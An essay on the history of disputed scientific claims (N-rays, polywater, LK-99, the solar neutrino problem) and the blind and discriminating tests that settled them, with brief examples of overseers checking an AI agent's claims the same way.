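Other rules explained results that went in the wrong direction. In February 1904 Blondlot reported that the rays make a surface look brighter from straight ahead, dimmer from a very oblique angle, and unchanged from somewhere in between. He concluded that showing the experiments to an audience would be pointless, since people in different seats would see contradictory effects or none. The same month he announced a second type of ray that dims a light instead of brightening it. By then he could explain brightening, dimming or no change with his theory.

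Blondlot's photographs looked more objective. He exposed one half of a photographic plate to the spark with the rays blocked and the other half with the rays present, switching between them every five seconds in time with a metronome. In about forty such experiments, the half exposed with the rays came out stronger every time but one. He blamed the one failure on a badly adjusted spark that was "doubtless" not sensitive. He mentions no sign of bad adjustment except the failure itself, which is the circular reasoning that Collins called the experimenters' regress.

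### Wood's three hours in the laboratory

Robert W. Wood, an American specialist in optics who had also failed to find the rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. *Nature* published his letter describing the visit on 29 September, and Hines reprints it in full in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*.

Wood's hosts first showed him a spark that should have dimmed whenever he put his hand in the path of the rays. He saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. This explained his failure to see the effect, but it also implied that people with better eyes could tell when his hand was in the way without knowing where it was. Wood tested this by having his hosts call out those moments, which was probably the most useful thing he did during the visit. They never got it right, and they announced changes while he was holding his hand still.

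They also showed him the photographs. Wood estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25% from moment to moment, and he noticed that the person shifting the plate by hand knew which half was which. Staying half a second too long on one side each time would give that side 10% more light. The experimenters answered that they sometimes swapped the screens to rule out such accidents, but whoever moved the plate knew about the swap too.

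In the next demonstration, which used a prism, the rays passed through a slit about 3 mm wide, and the hosts located them with a line of glowing paint about half a millimetre wide. They claimed that moving this line by less than a tenth of a millimetre changed its brightness. A beam that broad shouldn't contain such fine detail, and Wood said he was surprised. They told him it was one of the "inexplicable and astonishing properties of the rays", treating the objection as another discovery. If the prism was producing the detail, the detail should have vanished without it, which would have given their answer some support. But when Wood removed the prism in the dark, the bright and dark places seemed to stay where they were.

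He then asked his hosts to tell from the glowing screen whether he had set the prism with its edge to the left or right. Blondlot's side got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

The last experiments used a large steel file, because Blondlot had reported that hardened steel gives off the rays. Bringing the file near spots of luminous paint was supposed to make them look clearer. Wood held it behind his back and moved only his arm, and his colleague described the same changes. In a dim room, this colleague could make out the hands of a clock only when the file was close to his eyes. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the clock hands remained just as visible. Wood records no excuse for this or for the missing prism, probably because his hosts didn't know about either.

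### Three guesses and a dozen photographs

The prism trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone guessing would get all three answers wrong one time in eight, and all three right just as often, so a perfect score wouldn't have shown much either. Three mistakes do count heavily against anyone who claims to see the effect reliably, because an observer who is right 95% of the time would get all three wrong only one time in 8,000. But fatigue, if it was real, could reduce even a good observer to guessing, and then the result would be equally likely whether or not the rays existed. The obvious remedy was to rest and repeat the test with more trials.

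Wood proposed a better test, in which one person would prepare two identical-looking screens, each made of thin aluminium sheets with paper sealed between them. The paper would be wet in one screen, to stop the rays, and dry in the other. The first person would choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice, while a second person, who didn't know which screen was in place, exposed a dozen or more plates. Sometimes the same screen would stay in place for two or three plates in a row, so that the second person couldn't guess from the order. Many physicists now hide the answer from themselves in a similar way while they analyse data.

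If a coin toss decides the screen each time, someone guessing would identify all twelve plates correctly one time in 4,096. The test allows one mistake in case of a bad spark, so a guesser would pass about one time in 315. If the rays showed up as reliably as they had in Blondlot's forty experiments, he would pass about 97% of the time, so anyone who trusted those photographs had good reason to accept the test.

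A French journal, the *Revue Scientifique*, later suggested a similar test with sealed boxes, some containing lead and others tempered steel. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) recounts that Blondlot was to identify the boxes that held steel, and that he refused, saying the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial". This seems inconsistent with his other work, in which he had reported to three figures how strongly the rays bent and thought he could tell a hardened chisel from a soft one by its rays.

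An overseer can use Wood's design when an AI system reports an effect that others can't reproduce. Suppose an agent claims that its change makes the shop's pages load faster, and blames the engineer's noisy computer when the engineer measures no difference. A script could randomly choose the old or new version for each of twelve batches of timings, without showing the agent the choices. The agent would then identify the batches from the new version using only the timings. If it does no better than chance, either the change has no effect or the effect is too small to show in those timings.

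### Why so many people confirmed the rays

Blondlot was one of many scientists who reported N-rays. The Spectator reports 176 original papers on the rays between 1903 and 1906, and later counts go up to about 300. Augustin Charpentier, a medical physicist at Nancy, reported that nerves and muscles emitted the rays, and other French scientists reported how well the rays passed through various materials.

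These confirmations were weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the observers were watching a faint glow and knew what they ought to see. Their findings also conflicted sometimes. Georges Sagnac deduced that the rays had long wavelengths, but Blondlot later decided that they were much shorter than those of light.

Ramsey and Haseman nearly added their own confirmation of N-rays. They hung a lead screen on cords so they could swing it silently in and out of the path of the rays. The spark dimmed when the screen swung in and brightened when it swung out, and after weeks of failure they thought they had succeeded. Then they rearranged the apparatus a little, and the effect reversed. They found that pressing anywhere on the table also changed the spark's brightness. The weight of the moving screen was tilting the table slightly, which disturbed the coil that powered the spark.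 If they had stopped at the result they hoped for, they could have published it in good faith.

Even so, they hesitated to say that the rays were imaginary, because they couldn't believe that such eminent physicists would publish results without being sure of them. They also noticed that until very recently every successful observer had been French. Some of Blondlot's defenders explained this by claiming that the Latin races had more sensitive brains. But French observers were also the most likely to expect success, and only a blind test could distinguish between the two explanations.

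Support fell quickly after Wood's letter. Hines quotes the historian Mary Jo Nye's finding that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirming account in the following years. According to Penny's *The Blondlot Bombshell* (1991), French physicists had by then tried experiments like the ones Wood suggested and found nothing.

Wood's account deserves some caution. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore raised doubts about it in a 1993 article whose title calls Wood a "Promethean Prankster". Wood admits that he arrived doubtful, and only he knew about the secret changes. He doesn't say how many times he tested his hosts with his hand, or who was reading the screen after he took the prism away.

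Later writers have added details that aren't in Wood's letter. According to MIT Libraries (2011), Wood put the prism in his pocket, and in *September 1904*, an article from the American Physical Society, he then asks Blondlot to repeat the measurements. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Blondlot and N-rays* adds an assistant who saw Wood putting the prism back, thought he was taking it out, and promptly stopped seeing the rays. If true, this would be a good test of expectation. Hines also dates the visit to 1903, a year too early. The case against N-rays doesn't depend on Wood's word, since other physicists had failed to find them before he went to Nancy.

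### Pathological science

In a 1953 talk, the American chemist Irving Langmuir used N-rays as an example of what he called pathological science, in which honest people fool themselves about effects they can barely detect. He listed six symptoms. The effect is faint and doesn't grow with its cause. It stays close to the limit of detection or needs many measurements. Its supporters claim great accuracy, propose theories that contradict experience, and answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot. Support rises to about half of those involved, then fades.

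N-rays fit most of this, but Langmuir's account of them differs from Blondlot's. Langmuir said that ten bricks charged with N-rays had no more effect than one, whereas Blondlot reported that the effect grew with each quartz plate he added to a stack.

Critics object that honest work on a real but faint effect can show several of the same symptoms, and that nobody can observe the last one, fading support, until the argument is over. A quick excuse may also be true. People later applied the label "pathological science" to polywater, and contamination was the correct explanation there.

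Another of Langmuir's examples suggests that passing a blind test isn't always enough. The American physicist Fred Allison claimed to identify chemicals by tiny changes in the timing of an optical effect, which he judged by eye. Colleagues prepared twenty or thirty solutions and labelled them secretly, and by Langmuir's account Allison identified them all. A chemistry journal published the result, but the method turned out not to work, and Langmuir couldn't explain the success. If the story is accurate, some clue to the answers probably leaked, and it would have been sensible to repeat the test with fresh solutions and different people in charge.

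## Polywater and the correct verdict of contamination

In 1962 Soviet chemists reported that water vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes could form a liquid much denser and thicker than water. They came to believe this was a new form of water, which American chemists later named polywater. Sceptics dismissed this challenge to the ordinary chemistry of water by arguing that the samples were contaminated, and they were right.

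When other laboratories found impurities in polywater, its supporters replied that those laboratories had contaminated their own samples. Both sides offered much the same excuse, contamination, and chemists needed several years of experiments to find out which side was right.

### Too little to analyse

Nikolai Fedyakin first saw the liquid at a small institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow. Boris Deryagin, an eminent Moscow chemist who studied how liquids behave next to solid surfaces, then took over the work. *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (Rousseau, 1992), an essay by one of the chemists who settled the dispute, describes the method. The experimenter places freshly drawn glass capillaries, tubes about as thin as a hair, in air almost saturated with water. Over a few days, some liquid condenses inside them. The ordinary water then evaporates and leaves a thick residue, the polywater.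 Evaporation would also concentrate anything dissolved in the water.

The residue turned glassy at about −50 °C and boiled near 300 °C. Penny (1990), in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, adds that Deryagin's group found it 15 times as viscous as water. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O*, a 1969 news report, gives densities from 1.01 to 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre, against 1.0 for ordinary water. A pure liquid has one density at a given temperature, while the density of a solution depends on how much is dissolved in it, so this spread was a hint of impurity, though the samples could also have been polywater mixed with varying amounts of ordinary water.

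Nobody could make enough of the liquid to analyse it properly. London South Bank University describes droplets of less than a tenth of a microgram. In *Polywater* (1972), a report from a Canadian government laboratory, Manning, Adams and colleagues later found about 0.1% solid material in their own version. At that concentration, such a droplet would contain less than a ten-thousandth of a microgram of impurity. Brian Pethica, who led a British group at Unilever, confirmed some of Deryagin's results in April 1969, but warned that nobody would know whether polywater was a new form of water or just an impure solution until someone made larger amounts.

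### The spectrum that persuaded chemists

Two months later Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards and their colleagues published what looked like the missing evidence. They passed infrared light through the liquid and recorded which frequencies it absorbed. Those frequencies depend on the masses of the atoms and the stiffness of the bonds between them, so chemists use the pattern, called a spectrum, to identify substances. Slate (2013), which interviewed Stromberg, reports that the team compared polywater's spectrum with about 100,000 others and found no match.

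Ordinary water absorbs strongly at frequencies around 3,400 waves per centimetre. Polywater didn't, but it absorbed strongly near 1,595. The team attributed this to the stretching of an unusually strong bond between hydrogen and oxygen. *Hydrogen bonding and polywater in clay water systems* reports that they calculated the bond's energy as 60 to 100 kilocalories, compared with 4 for the bonds that normally hold water molecules together. They proposed that the molecules had joined into a polymer, a large network of repeating units.

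They also checked for contamination. According to Physics Today, two kinds of chemical analysis showed no impurities, and a microprobe, which identifies elements in a tiny spot, found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium. The spectrum didn't resemble those of silica gel, oil or grease.

Even a sceptic had reason to take this seriously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemist gave polywater a 5% chance beforehand and thought that real polywater would produce such a spectrum half the time, and contamination one time in a hundred. The spectrum should raise the chemist's estimate to about 72%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the untested belief that contamination would rarely produce such a spectrum. The search through 100,000 spectra supported that belief less than it might seem to, because a mixture of contaminants need not match any single entry.

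Theorists then calculated that the proposed structures were stable, but their methods were a poor test. Manning and colleagues applied one of the popular methods to Lippincott's ring of six molecules and to a five-sided ring they had made up, and both came out as very stable. Six molecules of ordinary water came out as even more stable. Two of the leading theorists, Leland Allen and Peter Kollman, withdrew their model in 1971.

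### From "dirt" to named impurities

Many of the early critics suspected contamination but had little evidence for it. A chemical physicist told Physics Today in 1969 that the water might have picked up silicates, which glass is made from, although the spectra showed no sign of them. Two groups noticed that nobody had used the same capillary for more than one sample, which suggested to them that the glass was releasing something into the water. Lippincott replied that fresh tubes had been convenient, and that he saw no reason why a tube couldn't be reused. Reusing one would have been an easy test, because if the liquid came from material on the surface of the glass, the yield should have fallen as that material ran out.

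Critics had a better argument based on energy. Deryagin thought polywater was more stable than ordinary water. If so, the world's water should have turned into polywater long ago, since water and quartz have been in contact for millions of years. But this didn't quite rule polywater out, because a large energy barrier might have kept ordinary water from changing into it, just as one makes diamond change into graphite very slowly.

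The evidence of impurities came from several laboratories. Rousseau, then working with Sergio Porto at the University of Southern California, pointed a laser at some polywater and it turned into black char, which no form of pure water could do. After he moved to Bell Laboratories, chemists there helped him analyse more of his samples, which he reports contained up to 60% sodium, 15% chlorine and 15% sulphate. Manning and colleagues passed water vapour through porous glass to make larger amounts of liquid, and a microprobe found 5 to 10% silicon and 1 to 5% sodium in the solid that separated from it.

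The analysts had made all of these samples themselves. The most telling analysis was of Deryagin's own samples. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* (October 1970) reports that critics had challenged him to let impartial scientists examine his polywater, and that he gave 25 tiny samples to the Soviet Academy's Institute of Chemical Physics. V. L. Talrose analyzed them there with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules and their fragments by mass. According to Rousseau, Talrose found lipids and phospholipids, fatty substances common in living things, in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. His results appeared in a Soviet journal that few Western chemists read. Penny dates the analysis to 1968, a year before the spectrum made polywater famous.

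The laboratories disagreed about what the contaminant was. Rousseau found a great deal of sodium and hardly any silicon, the Canadians found mostly silicon, and Talrose found fats. A contamination theory that accepts any contaminant could be adjusted to fit any result, like the excuses for N-rays. But many different dissolved substances make water denser and lower its freezing point, so several contaminants could plausibly have produced those properties. The infrared spectrum was much more specific and needed its own explanation.

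### Sweat in the spectrometer

After reading about Talrose's results, Rousseau played a hard game of handball in June 1970, wrung the sweat from his T-shirt into a flask and evaporated it to a gummy residue. The residue's infrared spectrum looked very much like polywater's. He published the comparison in *Science* in January 1971.

Rousseau showed that sweat, a specific contaminant, gave nearly the same spectrum as polywater. Anyone can attribute a strange sample to contamination, but before this experiment that didn't explain why the spectrum looked as it did. Sweat could easily have given a different spectrum, which would have counted against this version of the explanation. Since the two nearly matched, chemists could no longer assume that only a new form of water would produce the spectrum. If the chemist in the earlier example now thinks that this kind of contamination would produce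 it half the time, the chance of polywater falls from 72% back to 5%.

The experiment showed that sweat could produce a spectrum like polywater's, but not that sweat was in the tubes. Talrose's discovery of fats in Deryagin's samples gave some evidence that those samples contained it. Time quotes Robert Davis, a Purdue University chemist who worked with Rousseau, as explaining that people give off an invisible cloud of organic salts, which could settle on glass even when it was handled carefully. But silica could produce a similar spectrum too. Manning and colleagues recount that another group repeatedly condensed and evaporated water on silica powder and got a thick liquid, which dried to a glass with a spectrum like polywater's.

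London South Bank University considers sweat a very unlikely contaminant in the original experiments, but a more plausible one in later samples prepared in a hurry. The source of the silica was also a puzzle, because quartz barely dissolves in water. Ninham (2019), in *B. V. Derjaguin and J. Theo. G. Overbeek. Their Times, and Ours*, describes later work suggesting that a layer of dissolved glass about one molecule thick could explain similar effects in thin films. Chemists therefore had much better grounds for attributing polywater's properties to impurities in general than to any particular impurity.

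Removing the suspected cause is a useful second test. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971), in *The spectra of polywater*, found that no polywater formed when they steamed the apparatus thoroughly. They suggested that people had introduced the impurities by handling the capillaries. Davis noted that attempts to make polywater in polyethylene tubes had always failed, but this is weaker evidence because its supporters thought it needed a quartz or glass surface to form.

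Rousseau also ran a test that didn't require identifying the contaminants. If the band at 1,595 came from hydrogen bound to oxygen, then polywater made from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh twice as much, should vibrate more slowly. For a simple bond between the two elements, the band would move to about 1,160. Rousseau's heavy-water sample gave the same spectrum as polywater made from ordinary water, so the substance absorbing the light apparently wasn't water. One possible loophole is that ordinary water had got into his sample, as it seems to have done from the glass when the Canadians tried heavy water.

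An engineer can use both kinds of test on a coding agent's explanation for a failure. Suppose the agent blames a failing email test on an old order left in the test database. The engineer can add that order to a clean database and run the test on the original code. If the test fails with the same wrong total, the leftover order can cause the failure. The engineer should then delete the order and run the test on the agent's code, because that code might also be producing the wrong total.

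### "Ours is clean"

Deryagin and his supporters answered each of these findings, and some of their answers were reasonable. They accepted that Rousseau's samples were dirty but said that theirs weren't. At a 1970 conference at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, an audience member asked Deryagin about the impurities that other laboratories had found. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) quotes his reply: "I can't be responsible for the results that are bad and not by us." This was a fair objection, because sodium in a sample made in New Jersey is poor evidence about a sample made in Moscow. Similarly, the Canadian samples may not have been the same substance that Lippincott measured, since in liquid form they showed only the infrared bands of normal water.

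Talrose's analysis was harder to answer because it used Deryagin's own samples. Deryagin argued that only those 25 samples were contaminated. That was possible, since they might all have come from one bad batch, but then the natural next step was to hand over another 25 from a good batch.

Deryagin also said that he had since removed the organic contamination and that the strange properties remained. He argued that ordinary inorganic impurities couldn't account for all of them, because quartz dissolves in water only to about 0.02% and polywater kept its properties after distillation, which normally leaves dissolved solids behind. Manning and colleagues replied that some compounds of silicon and boron can be distilled, and so can a silica sol, a suspension of very fine silica particles in water. In 1971, an American group gave Deryagin some support. They found no significant silicon, boron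 or aluminium in polywater from cleaned capillaries, and concluded that a form of water stable to about 400 °C must be present.

Deryagin's own papers had contained some contrary evidence since 1962, when he and Fedyakin reported that acetone condensing in capillaries also became unusually viscous. Acetone molecules can't link through hydrogen the way the proposed polymer required. Either acetone had its own new form, or the capillaries were changing both liquids in some more ordinary way.

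Deryagin's claim about purification made the defence testable. Supporters could otherwise have dismissed every analysis of a dirty sample by saying that the sample wasn't real polywater. If polywater was real, a sample should stay anomalous however thoroughly he cleaned it, but if impurities were the cause, the anomaly should disappear with them. Failure to find any sample that was both clean and anomalous would therefore count against him. Manning and colleagues set much the same condition in 1972, when they recommended stopping research unless somebody made a large enough quantity and showed that it contained no impurities.

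Deryagin's own laboratory eventually got that result. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reports that his group detected silicon or other impurities with an electron probe, even in the cleanest samples of the anomalous liquid. He and his colleague Nikolai Churaev withdrew the claim in *Nature* in August 1973. Lecture slides from the University of Miami's *Fame and Shame* (2012) quote their letter as saying that no sample free of impurity atoms showed the anomalous properties, and that the properties should therefore be attributed to impurities.

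Writers disagree about how well Deryagin behaved. Distillations calls him stubborn, and he held out for about five years after Talrose's analysis. Lippincott and Stromberg were already expressing doubts at Lehigh, where Lippincott said he was having trouble repeating his own results. Turro's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* says that Deryagin's experiments were careful and reproducible, and that he conceded readily and honestly once better equipment showed the impurities. Both descriptions seem fair, since he held on to his excuses for too long but kept testing the one that could be proved wrong and accepted the result.

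### Right before they could show it

The first people who said polywater was "dirt" were right, and they had good reason to think polywater improbable. But in 1969 they couldn't say what the dirt was, how it had passed the impurity checks or why it gave that spectrum. They could have dismissed a real discovery just as easily with the same explanation. An overseer who accepted it then would have been right, but by a method that also rejects real anomalies.

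Polywater's low odds of being real were a good reason to withhold belief and to look hard for the contaminant. Rousseau thinks the worst failing in such cases is that investigators avoid the one experiment that could disprove their claim and keep measuring variants of the effect instead. He was on the winning side of the argument, and his description doesn't fit Deryagin's last experiments very well. Sceptics can make the same mistake, though, if they settle on a plausible explanation and never check that it produces the result.

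### LK-99

Physicists went through a similar argument much faster in 2023. That July a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a lead phosphate compound containing some copper, was a superconductor at room temperature, meaning that it carried electricity with no resistance. Part of their evidence was a sudden drop in its resistance at about 105 °C. The American chemist Prashant Jain recognised this as roughly the temperature at which copper sulphide, a by-product of the LK-99 recipe, changes its crystal structure and becomes a much better conductor.

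A group in Beijing led by Jianlin Luo then compared samples containing different amounts of copper sulphide. The resistance of a sample with a lot of it fell sharply near the expected temperature, but that of a sample with only a little did not. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart removed the suspected cause by growing pure crystals of LK-99, which were insulators. All of this took about a month. Some members of the original team later claimed superconductivity in related materials, but no independent laboratory has confirmed it in LK-99, and physicists generally regard the LK-99 claim as refuted.

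## The missing solar neutrinos and a discrepancy that survived every check

The shortage of neutrinos from the sun was real, unlike the false discoveries of N-rays, polywater and LK-99. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that the sun's nuclear reactions produce in enormous numbers, and almost all of them pass through the Earth. In 1967 the American chemist Raymond Davis began looking for them in a South Dakota gold mine and detected only about a third as many as physicists had predicted.

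Davis's detector tested a prediction that combined a model of the sun, which gave the number of neutrinos the sun makes, with the accepted theory of neutrinos, in which they reach the Earth unchanged. His count could be low because he was losing part of the signal, because the sun was making fewer neutrinos than the model implied, or because something happened to the neutrinos on the way. It took physicists until 2002 to show beyond much doubt that neutrinos change on the way.

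### A few atoms in a tank of cleaning fluid

A neutrino with enough energy can turn an atom of chlorine-37, which makes up about a quarter of natural chlorine, into argon-37. Argon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it should be easy to flush out of a liquid. In his Nobel lecture, *A half-century with solar neutrinos*, Davis (2003) describes a tank of 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of perchloroethylene, a chlorine-rich cleaning fluid. The tank was nearly 1,500 metres down in the Homestake mine, where the rock blocked most of the cosmic rays that can also produce argon-37.

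Every two or three months, the team bubbled helium through the fluid for about 20 hours, which swept out about 95% of the argon. A charcoal trap cooled with liquid nitrogen caught the argon, which the team then purified and put in a counter that held less than a cubic centimetre. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days. When an atom decays back into chlorine, it releases a little energy, which the counter registers as an electrical pulse. In *Solar Neutrinos*, John Bahcall, the astrophysicist who made most of the predictions for the experiment, puts the usual yield at about 15 atoms of argon-37 from a tank containing more than 10³⁰ atoms.

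Physicists measure these rates in solar neutrino units, or SNU. One SNU is one capture per second among 10³⁶ target atoms, which in Davis's tank meant about one new argon atom every six days. In 108 runs over 25 years, the team found an average of 2.56 SNU, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.16 and another 0.16 for possible errors in the method. The solar model of 2001 predicted 7.6 SNU, with an uncertainty of a little over 1. The tank produced about one argon atom every two days, while the model predicted nearly three atoms in the same time. The gap was more than four times the combined uncertainty.

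### Who blamed what

Davis at first thought the solar model was probably wrong, while many other physicists blamed his experiment. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested a third explanation, neutrino oscillation, in which neutrinos switch from one type to another as they travel. Physicists now know of three types, named after the electron, the muon and the tau. The sun makes only electron neutrinos, and at solar energies chlorine captures only that type, so any that had switched would pass through the tank uncounted.

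Bahcall and Davis (2000) recall in *The beginning of a new science* that nearly all the particle physicists they talked to did not believe the missing neutrinos had switched type, or oscillated. Opinion softened after 1985, when Stanislav Mikheyev and Alexei Smirnov showed that the sun's matter could make the switching much more efficient. By 2000, Bahcall and Davis were calling oscillation the consensus view. Yet Bahcall later wrote that until June 2001 most physicists took the missing neutrinos as a sign that astronomers misunderstood the sun's reactions. The two recollections are hard to reconcile, though he may have had different groups of physicists in mind.

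### Ten years of tests on the tank

Pinch (1982) traces the doubts about the tank through letters and interviews in *The development of solar-neutrino astronomy*, a thesis he wrote under the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1967 Davis asked Bahcall for any other tests that he or his colleagues could think of, and the astrophysicists kept suggesting tests for years. Davis answered most of their doubts by calibration, the first strategy on Allan Franklin's list.

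The simplest worry was that the helium left argon behind. To test this, Davis added a small, measured amount of non-radioactive argon at the start of each run and checked how much came out. In the first good run, he recovered 94%. He alternated between argon-36 and argon-38, and also measured argon-40, which makes up nearly all of the argon in air and would have revealed a leak.

Every counter registers some pulses from stray radiation, and Davis had to subtract this background. Early in 1968 Bahcall wrote to him that the simplest explanation of the low result was that Davis was subtracting too much. More runs and better counters satisfied Bahcall that this was not the cause. In 1970 the team also began using electronics that measured how quickly each pulse rose, because argon-37 gives a sharper pulse than most stray radiation. Davis remembered a clear signal after about a year, but according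 to the contemporary reports in Pinch, he was still giving only an upper limit of 1 SNU in 1972. In 1978 he reported 1.6 ± 0.4 SNU.

Two further tests put known amounts of argon-37 itself into the tank. In 1967, the team lowered a neutron source into a tube inside the tank to produce argon-37 in the fluid, and recovered as much as they expected. The expected amount was somewhat uncertain because it was scaled up from similar tests in smaller tanks. In 1972, at a meeting in California, the nuclear physicist William Fowler suggested adding a fixed number of argon-37 atoms directly. The team added 500 and recovered them with the expected efficiency. Nobody told Davis how many atoms had gone in until he had finished counting, so this was the kind of blind test that Blondlot refused.

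That test still didn't rule out trapping, because the 500 atoms went in as ordinary gas. An argon atom made by a neutrino forms inside a molecule of cleaning fluid, possibly with an electric charge, and might stick to something. Kenneth Jacobs, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, argued in *Nature* in 1975 that argon could be getting trapped. He and a colleague, Robert Rood, had suggested that the fluid might form tiny globs of polymer around the argon. Rood stopped pursuing the idea after Davis took him through the tests he had already done. Most chemists thought trapping very unlikely, and Davis considered the extra checks expensive and probably pointless, but he made them anyway. In a test he finished in 1978, he prepared cleaning fluid containing radioactive chlorine-36, which decays into argon-36 inside the molecule, and recovered the expected amount of argon from a small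 tank.

None of these tests used neutrinos. The physicist Luis Alvarez had proposed placing a strong artificial neutrino source beside the tank, but the source alone would have cost about $400,000, and Davis thought it hazardous to move underground. The chance that chlorine would capture a neutrino therefore came from a calculation, which had some independent support. Bahcall had used his theory to predict how quickly calcium-37, an isotope nobody had yet seen, would decay. When physicists made some, its decay rate was within 25% of his figure.

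Pinch argues that even exhaustive testing can't solve Duhem's problem. He points out that nobody had repeated the experiment, and that many physicists accepted it partly because they trusted Davis. This is a fair description of the situation in 1978. But earlier tests had already ruled out the simpler faults, so Jacobs had to propose something much more specific than "the chemistry is wrong", and Davis could then test it.

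### Testing the sun without neutrinos

Most of the neutrinos that Davis could detect came from the decay of boron-8, which forms in a rare side branch of the sun's reactions. Their number depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the sun's centre, so a core only about 4% cooler than the model's would produce a third as many. Theorists proposed many ways the core might differ from the model. One group suggested that the sun got its energy from a black hole. Others suggested that the core might be spinning rapidly, have used up its hydrogen, or be in a temporary lull that wouldn't affect sunlight for millions of years.

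Astronomers could test the model separately by studying the sun's vibrations. Sound waves travel through the sun and make its surface rise and fall, and different waves reach different depths. Astronomers can compare the waves' frequencies to work out how fast sound travels at each depth. Sound moves more slowly in cooler gas, so if the core were 4% cooler with the same composition, sound would travel about 2% slower there. Scientific American's *Solving the Solar Neutrino Problem* reports that the frequencies predicted by the solar model agreed very well with the observations.

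This was strong evidence for the model because the vibrations don't involve argon or neutrinos, so a mistake in Davis's chemistry could not have affected them. The vibrations don't measure temperature directly, since the speed of sound also depends on what the gas is made of. Someone proposing a cooler core could assume a different composition to compensate, but that composition would have to fit the whole range of frequencies.

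### Detectors with different weaknesses

For about twenty years, Davis had the only working solar neutrino detector. In the late 1980s Kamiokande, a tank of water in a Japanese mine, began detecting solar neutrinos by a different method. When a neutrino hits an electron in the water, the electron moves off in nearly the same direction and gives out a cone of faint light. Sensors around the tank record this light, which shows the direction and time of each event. Davis's argon atoms carried no information about direction, and in 1978 he still couldn't be sure that solar neutrinos had produced them. Kamiokande's signal pointed back to the sun and was about half as strong as predicted, with no argon chemistry involved.

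In 1990 Bahcall and the physicist Hans Bethe combined the results of the two experiments. Bahcall told The Scientist that their argument showed errors in astronomical understanding were unlikely to account for both results. Rough arithmetic shows why. Boron neutrinos should have supplied about 6 SNU of Davis's predicted rate. If half of them were arriving, as Kamiokande's count implied, Davis should have measured about 3 SNU from boron alone, more than his total. He should also have detected neutrinos from beryllium, which the sun has to make before it can make boron. A cooler core would have reduced the boron neutrinos much more than the beryllium ones, but the beryllium neutrinos seemed to be missing altogether. The margin was small given the uncertainties of the time, and the argument assumed that both experiments were sound.

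In the 1990s two gallium detectors, SAGE in Russia and GALLEX in Italy, ruled out more of the solar explanations. Gallium can capture neutrinos with energies as low as 0.23 million electronvolts, compared with 0.81 million for chlorine, so these detectors could pick up neutrinos from the sun's basic reaction, the fusion of two protons. Astronomers can predict the number of these neutrinos quite reliably from the sun's brightness, because the same chain of reactions produces sunlight. *Measurement of the solar neutrino capture rate with gallium metal* (1999) gives SAGE's result as 67.2 SNU, with an uncertainty of about 8, against a prediction of 129. Neutrinos from proton fusion alone should have supplied about 70 SNU, which left no room in the measured total for neutrinos from the sun's other reactions.

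Both gallium teams also ran the test that Davis had avoided. They exposed the gallium to artificial neutrino sources, mostly intensely radioactive chromium, and counted the germanium atoms the neutrinos produced. Particle Data Group's *(A) Neutrino fluxes and event ratios* gives an average of 0.87 ± 0.05 of the expected number across four runs. The detectors were therefore not missing enough neutrinos to explain a solar shortfall of about half. The remaining 13% was too small to change that conclusion, but it later became an anomaly of its own.

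### Two counts in one tank

By then oscillation looked likely, but nobody had detected the solar neutrinos that had supposedly changed type. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, two kilometres down in a Canadian nickel mine, could do this because it contained 1,000 tons of heavy water. The hydrogen in heavy water has a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. An electron neutrino can be absorbed by that neutron and release an electron, a reaction that the other types can't cause at these energies. A neutrino of any type can split the nucleus and free the neutron. Physicists could therefore compare the number of electron neutrinos with the number of all neutrinos in the same tank. Each explanation of the missing neutrinos implied a different pair of results:

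| Cause of Davis's low count | Electron neutrinos | All neutrinos |
|---|---|---|
| His experiment lost argon | as predicted | as predicted |
| The sun makes too few | low | equally low |
| Neutrinos change type | low | as predicted |

This made it a discriminating test, and it didn't depend on the solar model being exactly right. Since the sun makes only electron neutrinos, any excess of the total over the electron neutrino count means that some have changed type, however many the sun produced.

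The first results, in June 2001, used only half of this design. The team measured 1.75 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and compared this with 2.32 million from Super-Kamiokande, Kamiokande's larger successor, which measured collisions with electrons. The two figures would have matched if only electron neutrinos were arriving. Muon and tau neutrinos also collide with electrons, but only about a seventh as often, so the extra 0.57 million implied roughly 4 million of them and a total between 5 and 6 million. Bahcall reports that about two thirds of the boron neutrinos had changed type and that the total agreed with the solar model.

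In 2002 the Sudbury team added its own count of all neutrinos. According to Scientific American, they reduced nearly half a billion recorded events to 2,928 candidates. They couldn't tell which reaction had caused any single event, so they used differences in the reactions' typical energies, directions and positions in the tank to estimate how many events each had caused. They attributed 1,967 events to absorption, 576 to splitting, 263 to collisions with electrons and 122 to background. The results were 1.75 million electron neutrinos and 5.09 million neutrinos of all types, a difference of more than five times the experimental uncertainty. The solar model had predicted about 5 million.

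The two counts came from the same tank but relied on different reactions, so an error in detecting the freed neutrons could still have distorted the comparison. The team calibrated the detector with a laser and radioactive sources of known energy, then added two tons of salt to the water, which made the neutrons much easier to detect. In 2003 the new measurement agreed with the old one. A Japanese detector called KamLAND also found that antineutrinos from nuclear reactors were disappearing before they reached it, as oscillation predicted. Davis's count and Bahcall's solar model had both been essentially right, and the mistake was in the auxiliary assumption connecting them, that neutrinos don't change type on their way from the Sun.

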